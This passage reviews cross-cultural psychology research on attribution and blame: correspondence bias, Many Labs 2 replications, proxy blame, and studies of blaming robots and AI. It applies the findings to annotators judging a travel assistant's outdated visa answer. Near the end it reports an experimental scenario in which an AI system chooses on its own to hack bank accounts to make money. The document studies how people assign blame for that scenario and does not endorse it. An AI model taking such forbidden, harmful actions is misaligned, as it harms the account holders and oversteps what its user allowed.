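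The difference also depended on how much the essay revealed about the writer's attitude, which Miyamoto and Kitayama varied. When the essay was good evidence of what the writer thought, Americans and Japanese showed an equally strong bias. When it revealed very little, the Americans still inferred an attitude but the Japanese did not. In a second study, the researchers traced part of this difference to the inferences that participants made explicitly while judging the writer.

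This may explain why *The Fundamental Fundamental Attribution Error* (Krull et al., 1999) found no difference between participants from individualist and collectivist cultures. If the study's materials seemed revealing enough, both groups would have shown the bias, as in the first half of the Japanese result.

Researchers in the late 1990s found that making the assignment more noticeable weakened Koreans' bias but not Americans', which fits the account of Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan. The Duke students had similarly learned nothing from writing an assigned speech. Mental effort may also affect the bias. *When Age and Culture Interact*, a study of younger and older adults, cites evidence that the cultural difference grows when people have to do something else at the same time, because Americans find it demanding to allow for the situation. Annotators who work quickly might therefore differ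 more between countries than annotators with time to think, although these experiments did not involve annotation.

### Many Labs 2

Klein and colleagues retested 28 psychological findings with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved the methods before data collection, and each participant did about half of the tasks. For the correspondence-bias task, local teams replaced names and places with familiar ones and adapted the essay to whether their country had the death penalty. Participants couldn't move on from the essay for at least ten seconds, which made them more likely to read it.

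The bias appeared in every sample. Among 7,197 participants, the average estimate was 10.98 for writers assigned to support the death penalty and 4.45 for those assigned to oppose it (*d* = 1.82). Klein and colleagues also compared "WEIRD" samples (*d* = 1.81) with "less WEIRD" ones (*d* = 1.84), and the difference was not significant (*p* = .23).

Few findings in social psychology are as solid as correspondence bias. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful replication of Miyamoto and Kitayama, but only for the bias itself and not for the cultural variation.

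Researchers dispute whether Many Labs 2 also refuted that variation. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argue that the project had little cultural variety and little power to detect cultural differences. According to their preprint, *A Problem in Theory and More*, about 39% of participants were in the United States, and most of the rest were students or online workers who probably resemble Americans more than their compatriots do. On a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, the average participant's country was closer to the United States than Germany is.

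The division into two groups was also crude. Klein and colleagues scored each country on the five letters of WEIRD, averaged the scores, and split the samples at the mean. As Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out, this put Chile with Germany and Sweden, but Uruguay with the less WEIRD countries. South Africa was in the same group as China and India. Klein and colleagues also classified participants by where they took part rather than where they came from, although migrants made up as much as 61% of the participants in the United Arab Emirates.

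Going by their published ranges, the true difference between the two averages, 1.81 and 1.84, is probably no larger than about 0.15 in either direction. The objection is that an average can hide differences between the countries it combines. If Japanese students showed a weak bias and Brazilian and Nigerian students a strong one, the less WEIRD average could easily match the WEIRD one. About 65% of the variation between samples was more than chance would produce, so something about the samples did make the bias stronger or weaker, but the WEIRD split explained almost none of that variation.

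Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also reanalysed the data with other measures of culture. The effects of culture across the replicated studies became slightly larger, but the conclusions of Many Labs 2 did not substantially change. This result is more credible because several of these critics are known for research on cultural differences and would presumably have been glad to find some. However, the new measures could not make up for the lack of Japanese participants.

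Japan supplied only one of the project's 125 samples. Miyamoto and Kitayama published a reply, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report* lists as *Cultural Differences in Correspondence Bias Are Systematic and Multifaceted*. An anonymous notebook, *Data Prepping*, seems to follow the reply's analysis using a third of the data. In the notebook, the difference in the essay's effect between the United States (794 participants) and Japan (38) was only just significant (*p* = .04), while the difference between the United States and China was clearer (*p* < .001). The printed statistics do not show which country had the stronger bias, so this is at most a hint that the broad comparison hides differences between particular countries.

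It is also unclear which of Miyamoto and Kitayama's two versions of the essay the replication essay resembles more. Klein and colleagues state that they removed the "low-diagnosticity" condition, in which the essay reveals little. If so, they kept the version for which Miyamoto and Kitayama had found no cultural difference, and their result agrees with the original study. But the original effects they compare their result with, 2.47 and 0.74, must come from a version on which the countries differed, and *Data Prepping* describes the replication essay as low in persuasiveness.

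People in many countries infer a writer's attitude from an assigned essay, and rich Western countries are unlikely to differ greatly from all others in this tendency. Americans and Japanese may still differ when the essay is weak, but the evidence for this comes mainly from about a hundred students.

### What the actor will do next

Klein and colleagues also asked participants what the writer would say about the death penalty if free to talk. The average answers were 10.17 for writers who had argued in favour and 4.96 for those who had argued against (*d* = 1.40), so participants expected writers to repeat an assigned opinion in free conversation. The effect is smaller than the 1.82 for attitudes, but the two are not strictly comparable because only the attitude figure is adjusted for how constrained each participant thought the writer was. This follow-up analysis combines all the samples,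 so it does not compare countries.

In *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Inference*, Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett (2002) asked Koreans and Americans to predict people's behaviour. Both groups used traits, but the Koreans gave more weight to the situation when information about it was prominent. In a questionnaire, the two groups agreed about equally that behaviour comes from personality, but the Koreans agreed more strongly that it also comes from the situation.

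This suggests that Korean and American annotators would make similar predictions about the visa assistant if they knew only that it had repeated an outdated rule. Their predictions might diverge if they also learned that the next user will paste in the current text of the law. The Koreans would then be more likely to expect a correct answer, and they would probably be right.

In *Culture, Change, and Prediction* (Ji, Nisbett and Su, 2001), Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to expect a present state of affairs to change, or a trend to slow down or reverse. Expecting change is different from paying attention to the situation. Someone could think an assistant is careless by nature, ignore the pasted paragraph, and still expect the assistant to do better next month.

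Whether that expectation is sensible depends on what "the assistant" means. A trained model does not change between conversations unless the developer changes it or gives it a memory. Given the same paragraph again, it will tend to make the same mistake, with some random variation. But a company may replace the model behind a product several times a year without changing the product's name. A question such as "How likely is this assistant to make the same mistake again?" should therefore specify whether "this assistant" refers to the same model tomorrow or the company's product in six months. Otherwise, if Chinese and American annotators answer differently, the reason could be either how they interpret "this assistant" or how much change they expect.

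The opposite problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once we know an outcome, that we would have expected it. Choi and Nisbett (2000), in *Cultural Psychology of Surprise*, told Koreans and Americans about a kind and religious young man who met someone in need of help. When they learned that he had not helped, the Koreans were less surprised than the Americans and more likely to believe that they would have expected this, although Koreans who did not know the outcome had not expected it.

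Choi and Nisbett explain this by how many causes people consider relevant. A person who believes that almost anything can influence behaviour will find an explanation for almost any outcome, and an easily explained outcome hardly seems surprising. This is a drawback because surprise prompts people to revise mistaken theories.

The result suggests that researchers should be careful how they ask for predictability judgements. If an annotator first learns that the visa rule has changed and then rates how foreseeable the mistake was, the rating mixes forecast with hindsight, perhaps in different proportions in different countries. A developer could avoid this by asking for the prediction first and revealing the correct rule afterwards.

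### Assuming that others agree

Annotators also have to guess what other people would want. Someone who rates a travel answer for a stranger has to guess whether most travellers would want a warning about an old source or would have checked the date themselves. People tend to base such guesses on themselves. In the false consensus effect, people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. A small effect can be reasonable, because a person's own choice is some evidence of what others would choose.

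Klein and colleagues tested this with two hypothetical situations. In one, about a traffic ticket, participants who chose a certain option thought that 72% of others would choose it, while those who rejected it thought 49% would. In the other, set in a supermarket, the estimates were 69% and 43%. Neither effect differed significantly between the WEIRD and less WEIRD samples.

In *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, Choi and Cha (2019) expected that the effect could be stronger among East Asians, who may be keener to see themselves as similar to others, or weaker, because they may also know better what others do. They asked 70 European American and 53 Korean students to answer 13 yes-or-no questions and to estimate how many students would answer yes. The table gives the gap between the estimates of those who said yes and those who said no, averaged over the questions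 in each category.

| Topic | Example | European Americans | Koreans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political expectations | A female president within ten years | 19 points | 35 points |
| Personal problems | Difficulty controlling one's temper | 14 points | 21 points |
| Traits and views | Being optimistic | 20 points | 9 points |

The Koreans showed the stronger effect on the first two topics and the weaker one on the third. Choi and Cha call the reversal unexpected, but most of it comes from one question, whether the student supported women's liberty. The gap on this question was 46 points among the Americans and 14 among the Koreans. The published statistics imply that only two or three of the Americans answered no, so the American figure depends on very few people's guesses. Without this question, there would be almost no reversal, because the averages for traits and views would be about 11 and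 8 points.

In a second study, about how to act in two conflicts, the effect again tended to be stronger among Koreans. For annotation, the size of the effect in both countries may matter more than the difference between them. An annotator who always checks the date of a web page will probably overestimate how many travellers do so, and may therefore consider a warning unnecessary. Telling annotators to "think of the typical user" would not help much, because they base their idea of that user partly on themselves.

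Choi and Cha also describe an earlier experiment in which people explained why Ralph had tripped over Joan's feet while dancing. Learning that almost everyone trips over Joan's feet hardly affected the Americans' explanations, but the Koreans took it into account. A developer gets the same kind of evidence by pasting the outdated paragraph into other assistants. Seeing the results of such a test ("nine of ten assistants repeated this rule") might influence annotators in some countries more than in others.

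### The system prompt as an assigned topic

A system prompt plays roughly the same role for a language model as the exam question did for the student. But the readers at Duke knew about the assignment, whereas annotators usually see only the conversation. This makes annotators more like the readers who believed that the writer had chosen freely. In the first experiment, those readers drew a conclusion twice as strong as the readers who knew the position was assigned.

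Hiding the system prompt, like hiding the pasted paragraph, may therefore make labels from different countries more similar. Showing annotators the prompt might make their labels fairer to the model on average, but also increase the differences between countries.

Annotators can see the user's request, so this case more closely resembles the assigned essay. If a user asks for a speech in favour of the death penalty and the model writes one, many annotators will probably suspect the model of supporting the death penalty. Good writing may strengthen this suspicion. Klein and colleagues found a stronger bias among participants who considered the essay more persuasive, and language models write fluently on either side of most questions. Americans and Japanese differed only when the essay revealed little about its writer, so they may differ least when judging a polished answer from a model.

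A model that follows a bad instruction reveals more than a student who writes what the exam demands. Nearly every student would do the same, so the student's answer reveals almost nothing. The model has shown that it follows such instructions, and the developer may well want to train this out of it. An annotator who thinks "this assistant believes anything it reads" is therefore making a reasonable guess about what it will do with the next document. But concluding that "this assistant believes that no visa is necessary" repeats the mistake of the readers at Duke, since the assistant might give the correct rule if nobody had pasted in the wrong one.

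Disobeying an instruction can also be revealing. In Jones and Harris's second experiment, some writers told to attack Castro produced a balanced speech instead. Readers judged them about as favourable to Castro as writers who had praised him on instruction. It can be just as revealing when an assistant repeats an old visa rule although its prompt tells it to check an official source, but only an annotator who can read the prompt will notice the disobedience.

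### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise about models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants saw whether one question had been answered correctly and judged whether another would be too. The researchers collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks and found them regular enough for a computer program to predict. They also compared people's expectations with what the models of the time could do.

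More capable models, such as GPT-4, sometimes did worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. When a model answered a hard question correctly, people became confident that it could answer other questions, including some that it got wrong. People had less confidence in weaker models, so they used them for fewer questions. Models have improved greatly since then, and the ranking of those models is out of date, but even a strong model can cause this problem if it makes mistakes where people do not expect them.

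Dreyfuss and Raux proposed a reason for such expectations in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). In their experiments, people judged AI by what is hard for humans. When an AI system failed a task that humans find easy, people took this as a sign that it performed poorly in general, although that need not be true of AI. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, answers that were less like what a person would say reduced trust, even when they were no less informative about the chatbot's quality.

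An annotator who sees the visa assistant repeat an outdated rule may conclude that it cannot be trusted with train times or currency either, because a human travel agent who made this mistake would probably be bad at the rest of the job. Neither team set out to compare countries. The Korean and American predictions of 2002 differed mainly in how the two groups used information about the situation, which suggests that a study comparing countries should vary this information as well as the model's first answer.

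## Blame and credit among people

Suppose a human travel agent, rather than an AI assistant, had relied on last year's handbook and told the traveller that no visa was needed. Observers would consider more than the cause in deciding how much to blame the agent, as the aunt did with the broken vases.

### From cause to blame

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe set out the questions that people work through when something bad has happened:

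1. Did someone cause it?
2. Did they do it intentionally?
3. If so, did they have a good reason?
4. If not, did they have a duty to prevent it?
5. Could they have prevented it? This requires both foreseeing the outcome and having the means to stop it.

The agent with the old handbook did not mean to strand anyone, but many people would blame the agent a good deal, because checking visa rules is part of the job and takes a minute. They would probably put less blame on a friend who gave the same advice over dinner, since the friend could have checked just as easily but had less of a duty to. They would probably also put less blame on an agent who had the same duty but couldn't check because the office had lost its internet connection.

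Circumstances can affect blame in several ways. A lost connection leaves a person without the means to act, and an overnight rule change makes the problem harder to foresee. A manager who forbids staff to spend time on checks may take on part of the blame. A questionnaire that offers only "the person" or "the situation" as the cause cannot distinguish these effects.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

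People's judgement of whether someone acted intentionally depends partly on whether the outcome is good. In a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company learns that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he cares only about profit, not about the environment, and goes ahead. Of the people who read this story, 82% thought that he harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read a version in which the programme helps the environment, only 23% thought that he helped it intentionally.

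Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in Many Labs 2 with 7,982 participants, who answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did it intentionally | 5.34 | 2.17 | 1.75 |
| Blame or praise he deserves | 6.03 | 2.54 | 2.42 |

Both differences are larger than in the original experiment, where *d* was 1.45 for intention and 1.55 for blame and praise.

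It can be reasonable to blame the chairman more for harming the environment than we praise him for helping it, because not caring about the environment is a fault in someone who damages it but hardly a merit in someone who happens to improve it. It is harder to justify calling the harm intentional but not the help, because the chairman knows and wants the same things in both stories, apart from the side effect. This difference is also hard to reconcile with the 2014 model, in which people decide whether an act was intentional before they assign blame. Some of Knobe's readers may have disapproved of the chairman first and called the harm intentional as a result.

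The effect appeared almost everywhere, but its size varied. About 95% of the samples showed a significant gap in the intention ratings, and none showed a significant gap in the opposite direction. Chance does not account for about 93% of the variation between samples, compared with 65% for correspondence bias. That percentage tends to rise with sample size, and Klein and colleagues consider the variation slight by another measure. But this was one of only three findings out of 28 whose strength differed significantly between the WEIRD and less WEIRD samples, though that split did not explain most of the variation. These figures are for intention, so they do not show how much blame and praise varied.

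A travel company that launches an assistant purely for profit, knowing that it will save many customers time and strand a few, is in much the same position as the chairman. If the result carries over, people will blame the company for stranding some customers far more than they praise it for saving others time.

### Taking credit

People often judge themselves more generously than they judge others. They tend to credit their successes to their own lasting qualities, such as talent, and blame their failures on bad luck or circumstances. Psychologists call this the self-serving bias.

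Amy Mezulis and colleagues combined 266 studies of people's tendency to take more credit for success than blame for failure in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (2004). The average effect was very large (*d* = 0.96), but it varied from 1.05 in US samples to 0.70 in other Western samples and 0.30 in Asian ones. Part of the difference may come from what people are willing to write on a questionnaire, since boasting is considered ruder in some places than in others.

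The bias could matter where annotators write their own prompts. An annotator whose vague question led to a poor answer has a personal reason to blame the answer. The meta-analysis suggests that this bias may be stronger among American annotators than Asian ones, but its participants were explaining their own successes and failures, not rating replies to questions they had written.

### How much intention matters

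Most legal systems treat an accident more leniently than a deliberate act. In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), Clark Barrett and colleagues tested whether people across cultures do the same. They told stories about harmful acts, such as theft and poisoning, to people in eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, and in two Western communities, one in Los Angeles. In some versions the character acted deliberately, and in others by accident or with an excuse.

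People in all ten places took such things into account to some degree, but how much they did so varied widely by place and by type of harm. Intention mattered most in the Western communities and made little difference on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. One possible reason is that people in some Pacific societies consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking. The samples included only a few dozen people in each place.

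Some evidence also suggests that larger societies differ in which acts people consider intentional. Morris, Menon and Ames's *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* cites a survey in which Americans considered a wider range of individual acts intentional than Chinese participants did.

A related question is whether an act has to originate with the actor for the actor to be blamed for it. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages, each of whom read one of two murder stories. In one, Bill blows up his house with his wife and three children inside. He lives in a universe where every event follows inevitably from earlier ones, so the causes of his decision go back to the beginning of time. In the other, scientists have planted a chip in Martin's brain that will make him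 kill a friend if he decides not to. Martin decides on his own to kill the friend, so the scientists never intervene. He could not have avoided the murder, but it originated with him.

Participants tended to hold both men responsible. Americans, Europeans and people from the Middle East assigned more blame when the murder originated with the murderer. Asian participants paid little attention to whether it did.

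The two stories differ in other ways, however. Martin's victim was having an affair with Martin's wife, while Bill killed three children. This difference should make Bill look worse, so it cannot easily explain why Western participants judged Martin more harshly. But it could have hidden a similar effect among the Asian participants. Nearly a third of those who read about Bill misunderstood the story, compared with one in eight for Martin. The researchers excluded these people, but including them did not change the main result.

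### Groups and their leaders

People also treat groups as actors, saying that a company wanted something or that a government should have known. Tanya Menon and colleagues argued in 1999 that East Asians do this more readily than Americans. In their survey, as Morris and colleagues describe it, students in Singapore were less likely than Americans to agree that individuals have free will and follow their own direction, but more likely to agree that organisations do.

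Explanations classed as "situational" can still blame someone. Hannikainen and colleagues describe research in which people explained a mix-up of medicines at a children's hospital. Many participants called a pharmacy worker careless or irresponsible. Chinese participants tended to mention that the clinic had failed to check the quality of the medicine or to monitor its staff. Their explanation counts as situational on a scale from "person" to "situation", even though they were plainly faulting the clinic.

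An organization can't be imprisoned for the harm it causes. In *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) proposed that observers instead pass the blame on to whoever represents the organization at the time, even if that person had nothing to do with the harm. They call this proxy blame. In 1996, for example, the Japanese public learned that negligence at the health ministry had led to blood products contaminated with HIV, which killed hundreds of people with haemophilia. The minister apologised and took a 20% pay cut, despite having joined the ministry long after the damage.

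In one study, 56 students at Stanford and 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan read a story about a school cook who forgets to refrigerate the eggs, giving a pupil food poisoning. In one version, the principal retires after the incident and a new one arrives. The students rated how responsible each party was, from 1 (not responsible) to 4 (responsible).

| Party | Japanese students | American students |
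|---|---|---|
| Cook | 3.87 | 3.94 |
| School | 3.84 | 2.94 |
| Former principal | 3.13 | 2.32 |
| New principal | 2.16 | 1.29 |

The Japanese students and the Americans blamed the cook about equally, but the Japanese students blamed everyone else more than the Americans did. The new principal could not have caused the poisoning, and the researchers had excluded two Americans who thought he could have prevented it. Still, a 2 on this scale meant "not much", so the average Japanese student blamed the new principal only mildly.

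When Zemba and colleagues measured each rating against the student's own average, Japanese students still held the school and both principals more responsible than American students did, so the difference is probably not just a habit of giving higher numbers. The American students now seemed to blame the cook more, but this is partly due to the method, because blaming everyone else heavily raises a student's average and makes the same rating of the cook look lower.

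An earlier survey of 325 residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, suggests that people who hold a new boss "responsible" are blaming him, not just saying that he has to clean up the mess. In the survey's story, a delivery driver injures someone by speeding, and the driver's supervisor retires just afterwards. Residents who held the new supervisor more responsible were also more likely to want an apology and a financial penalty from him. Once the researchers allowed for their other answers, these residents were no more likely to think that he should improve safety training. Residents blamed the new supervisor less when the accident happened on the driver's day off, so even in Japan a leader's position is not enough to attract blame if observers do not see the harm as the company's doing.

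Professionals may reason in a similar way. In *Causal Attribution for Interfirm Contract Violation* (2007), Ray Friedman and colleagues asked Chinese and American commercial arbitrators about a company that had broken a contract. The Chinese arbitrators attributed the breach more to the company itself than the Americans did, and awarded higher damages. Based on the murder studies, one would have expected them to excuse the company because of its circumstances.

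Annotators judge companies' products, so these findings may be more relevant to their task than the findings about murders. If a new owner bought the travel assistant last month, a Japanese annotator might hold that owner more responsible for an error made before the sale than an American would.

### Citing circumstances without blaming less

East Asians' greater tendency to cite circumstances does not by itself show that they blame people less. It would show this only if they cited circumstances instead of the actor, and if people everywhere adjusted their blame equally to the causes they saw. The school-lunch study casts doubt on the first condition.

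In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) measured causal and moral judgements in the same people. They recruited 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, also on the street, and read them six stories about acts such as a man stealing a stranger's money or hitting his wife without provocation. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 9.

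| Rating | Seoul | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (1 = the kind of person he is, 9 = the situation) | 7.06 | 3.40 |
| Others would have done the same (9 = almost anyone) | 7.09 | 4.13 |
| The act (1 = extremely bad) | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| What the community would think of him (low = a bad person) | 2.59 | 2.43 |

People in Seoul and Los Angeles explained the acts very differently but judged them almost equally bad. In Los Angeles, people who gave one more point to the situation rated the acts about 0.11 points less bad, although this link was not quite significant. If the same link held between the cities, moral ratings in Seoul would have been about 0.4 points milder than those in Los Angeles. The actual difference was 0.03, and the sample sizes make a true difference of more than about a quarter of a point unlikely. In Seoul, people's explanations were not significantly linked to how bad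 they found the acts.

This result is limited evidence because the researchers chose obviously wrong acts, and nearly all the ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for differences between the cities. They suggest that explanations could matter more in ambiguous cases, and an outdated answer about visas is more ambiguous than wife-beating. The only story that participants in Seoul judged significantly less wrong was about a man who hits a friend for injuring him by accident.

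People can also condemn an act without blaming the person who did it. The average resident of Seoul seems to have thought that most men would hit their wives in the same situation (7.04 out of 9). Perhaps "the exact same situation" meant something different in Korean, even though a second translator had checked the wording by translating it back into English.

Participants in both cities judged the acts less severely when told that they had happened long ago or in a distant society, and this effect was larger in Seoul. Annotators usually judge conversations between a model and a stranger, who may live on another continent.

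Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025) tested the second condition, that people adjust their blame equally to the causes they see, in *Not That Important Why You Did It*. They showed students in Texas short descriptions of immoral acts, such as stealing and using a cousin's credit card. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much blame each person deserved and whether the person or the situation had mainly caused the act. The 76 East Asian Americans assigned slightly *more* blame than the 91 European Americans (5.47 compared with 5.24). For each point closer to "the person" on the cause scale, blame was 0.38 points higher among European Americans but only 0.23 points higher among East Asian Americans.

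By these figures, an East Asian American student and a European American student would assign equal blame only if the former rated a typical act a full point more situational. The general tendency to cite circumstances would have to be quite strong to produce a gap that large.

In two further studies, participants judged crimes and rated personal and situational causes on separate scales. Asian Americans, who in one study were mostly of South Asian background, chose slightly harsher punishments on average. Their punishments again depended less on what they thought had caused the crime. In one of the studies, however, this difference did not appear for mild crimes, which may be the better guide to everyday annotation.

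Park and colleagues cite research in which Americans based blame on whether offenders had acted of their free will, while Chinese participants cared more about how much the act disrupted social harmony. In the 2014 model's terms, two observers may agree that a travel agent acted under pressure and still set different standards for what the agent owes a client.

All of these students and online participants were in the United States, so the results may not hold in South Korea or India. The link between causes and blame could also look weaker among Asian Americans because they answered the question about causes less consistently. Participants rated blame or punishment before causes, so some may have picked causes to justify the blame they had already assigned, and European Americans may have felt more need to make the two match. Asking a random half of the participants about causes first would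 help show whether the order affected the results.

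## Blame and credit for machines in different countries

Although East Asians tend to cite circumstances more than Americans do, they may not blame an AI model less for a mistake. In studies of human wrongdoers, people in Seoul explained bad acts mainly by the situation but judged them about as harshly as people in Los Angeles did. Blame for machines is harder to predict, because people first have to decide whether a machine can deserve blame at all.

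### A repair robot in a coal mine

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) gave 811 Japanese students and 518 American online workers a story about four miners on a train that has lost its brakes. Opening a chute would stop the train, but another miner would fall through it and die. Depending on the version, either a repairman or an advanced repair robot must decide, and then opens the chute or does nothing. Participants said whether opening the chute was permissible, then rated on a slider how much blame the repairman or robot deserved.

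Some participants refused to judge the robot, writing, for instance, that it was just a robot or that its designers were to blame. Among those who read about the robot, 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese refused. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 16% of Japanese participants refused, compared with 32% in similar American studies. Japanese participants therefore seem somewhat more willing to treat a robot as something that can deserve blame.

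However, the Japanese students also assigned less blame, averaging 26.6 points compared with 36.5 in the United States, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. This fits the forecast, but the averages cover the repairman as well as the robot, so the Japanese students may just have been more lenient with everyone. They were also much younger, with an average age of 21 compared with 37 for the Americans.

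The two findings partly offset each other. Komatsu and colleagues excluded people who refused to judge the robot from these averages. If each refusal were counted as a zero, and if the averages are roughly right for the robot alone, the gap would shrink from about 10 points to 6.

Participants in both countries blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing (24 points and 14), but blamed the two about equally for opening the chute (42 and 41). The difference in blame for doing nothing was not significant in the American sample alone. Among people who had called opening the chute permissible, though, this gap was just under 17 points in both countries. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine why a man would hesitate to kill someone than why a robot would.

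Blaming machines is common outside these two samples too. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of military cases, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany rated an AI system's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale on average. They also blamed a human-robot team about as much as a team of two humans.

### A robot that apologises

Zhang and Kyong Lee (2025), in *But You Shouldn’t Blame Me*, studied what happens after a robot fails. Their 330 American and 368 South Korean participants judged failures of logic, meaning or syntax. Afterwards the robot apologised and took the blame, apologised but blamed something else, denied the failure, or did nothing to repair trust. The researchers measured four dimensions of blame, which extend Weiner's questions about causes. The visa case shows how they differ:

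| Dimension | Question | In the visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Locus | Is the cause inside or outside the machine? | The assistant's trust in supplied text, or the old paragraph |
| Stability | Will the cause last? | The assistant's habit will, but the next user may paste in something better |
| Personal controllability | Could the machine have controlled it? | It could have questioned the paragraph's date |
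| External controllability | Could someone else have controlled it? | The developer could have connected a visa database |

All three kinds of failure had a more negative effect on the Koreans than on the Americans, and the Koreans explained the failures less charitably. This surprised the researchers and is the opposite of the forecast. Apologies in which the robot blamed circumstances also worked no better with Koreans than with Americans, though one would expect them to if Koreans readily excuse people because of circumstances.

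Apologies and denials otherwise had broadly similar effects in the two countries. The main exception was syntax failures, after which Koreans responded much better to a robot that accepted the blame than to one that denied the failure. Participants also tended to trust the robot more when they thought the robot or someone else could have controlled the failure. This makes a good apology hard to write, because a robot that takes all the blame presumably suggests that nobody else could have prevented the failure.

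It is unclear why the Koreans were harsher. Zhang and Kyong Lee chose the two countries partly because their people have different histories of using technology. Perhaps the Koreans expected more of the robot and were more disappointed, a reaction that would have little to do with how they explain human behaviour.

### Advisers in India and the OECD

The forecast does no better in India, where Miller's adult participants were among the first people found to prefer situational explanations. *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) describes an experiment with 302 people in India and 351 from OECD countries, which are mostly rich. In a simulated rescue or military mission, participants had 30 seconds to choose between the option with the best expected result and the option most likely to help at least one person. A human expert advised them in one mission and an AI in the other. They then rated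 on seven-point scales how responsible they themselves, the expert, the AI, its programmer and its seller were for the outcome.

The OECD participants were fairly unwilling to hold the AI, its programmer or its producer responsible. The Indian participants rated all three as highly responsible. They also held the AI and the human expert equally responsible, whereas the OECD participants held the human more responsible than the AI.

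The Indian participants were probably not just giving higher ratings to everyone, because the two groups rated their own responsibility about equally. But those ratings were high in both groups, which left less room for a difference. The Indian participants were also recruited through Mechanical Turk and the OECD participants through Prolific, and the people who work on these sites may differ in more than nationality.

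These judgements had little visible effect on what people did. In both groups, participants were about as likely to follow the AI's advice as the human's.

### Credit and blame for the user

Someone who publishes a model's text may also receive credit or blame for it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who skims a blog post before putting it online. Robin either wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a personalised model trained further on Robin's writing. The post turns out either to help many people or to be full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

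| Country | People | Credit lost by using a standard model instead of no AI | Extra credit for a personalised model over a standard one | Extra blame for using a standard model instead of no AI | Extra blame for a personalised model over a standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 1.8 (n.s.) |
| United States | 463 | 24.7 | 17.6 | 5.5 (n.s.) | −2.7 (n.s.) |
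| Singapore | 288 | – | 17.6 | – | 3.7 (n.s.) |
| China | 603 | 11.8 | 5.1 (n.s.) | −3.1 (n.s.) | 5.3 |

"n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant. The Singapore data have gaps because a programming error spoiled the groups without AI.

People in all three countries with complete data gave Robin less credit for a post from a standard model. Personalising the model restored most of that credit in Britain and the United States, presumably because the model had learned from Robin's earlier effort, but it made less difference in China. Earp and colleagues had not planned to compare countries, but judging by their figures, the gap of about 12 points between the American and Chinese effects is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Britain and China is less certain.

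Only the British participants clearly blamed Robin more for using AI. The Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using a personalised model than a standard one, but this difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to it.

This experiment does not test the forecast directly, because nobody rated the model. Participants in China did not assign extra blame for using AI, which could mean that they blamed the model for the disinformation or that they didn't think AI made a difference. The results also don't divide neatly into East and West, since Singapore resembled the United States much more than China on credit.

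Participants in every country gave Robin more blame for harm than credit for benefit, although the two ratings used different questions. The pattern seems to be reversed for AI assistants. *Intelligence brings responsibility* found that people praised AI assistants more than they blamed them, perhaps because they did not think the assistants had intended anything. Whether this varies between countries is an open question.

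### How people divide the blame

The model, the traveller and the developer all contributed to the missed flight. Most research on how people divide blame among such parties, and most related work on AI, comes from Western countries. In *Understanding AI outputs*, Carman and Peters (2024) reviewed over 200 studies that tested AI systems' explanations on people. Nearly half did not report participants' cultural background, and 81% of the others sampled only WEIRD populations.

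Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran a set of experiments with only British and American participants, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the scenario, a user gives an AI system an instruction and the system hacks into bank accounts. The experiments varied how much the user had asked for. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. The table gives the user's average first and the AI's second.

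| Who decided what | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
| The AI chose both the goal and hacking | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |

When the user deliberately misused the AI, people picked the user as the main cause, even though the AI had carried out the theft and people often pick the last party in a chain of events. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under such instructions as having little freedom. When the AI chose the illegal method itself, people gave it most of the blame, and they blamed it hardly any more when it also chose the goal.

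People still blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. Blame averaged 94 for a person who decided to hack banks after an AI told them to make money, and 74 for an AI that made the same decision.

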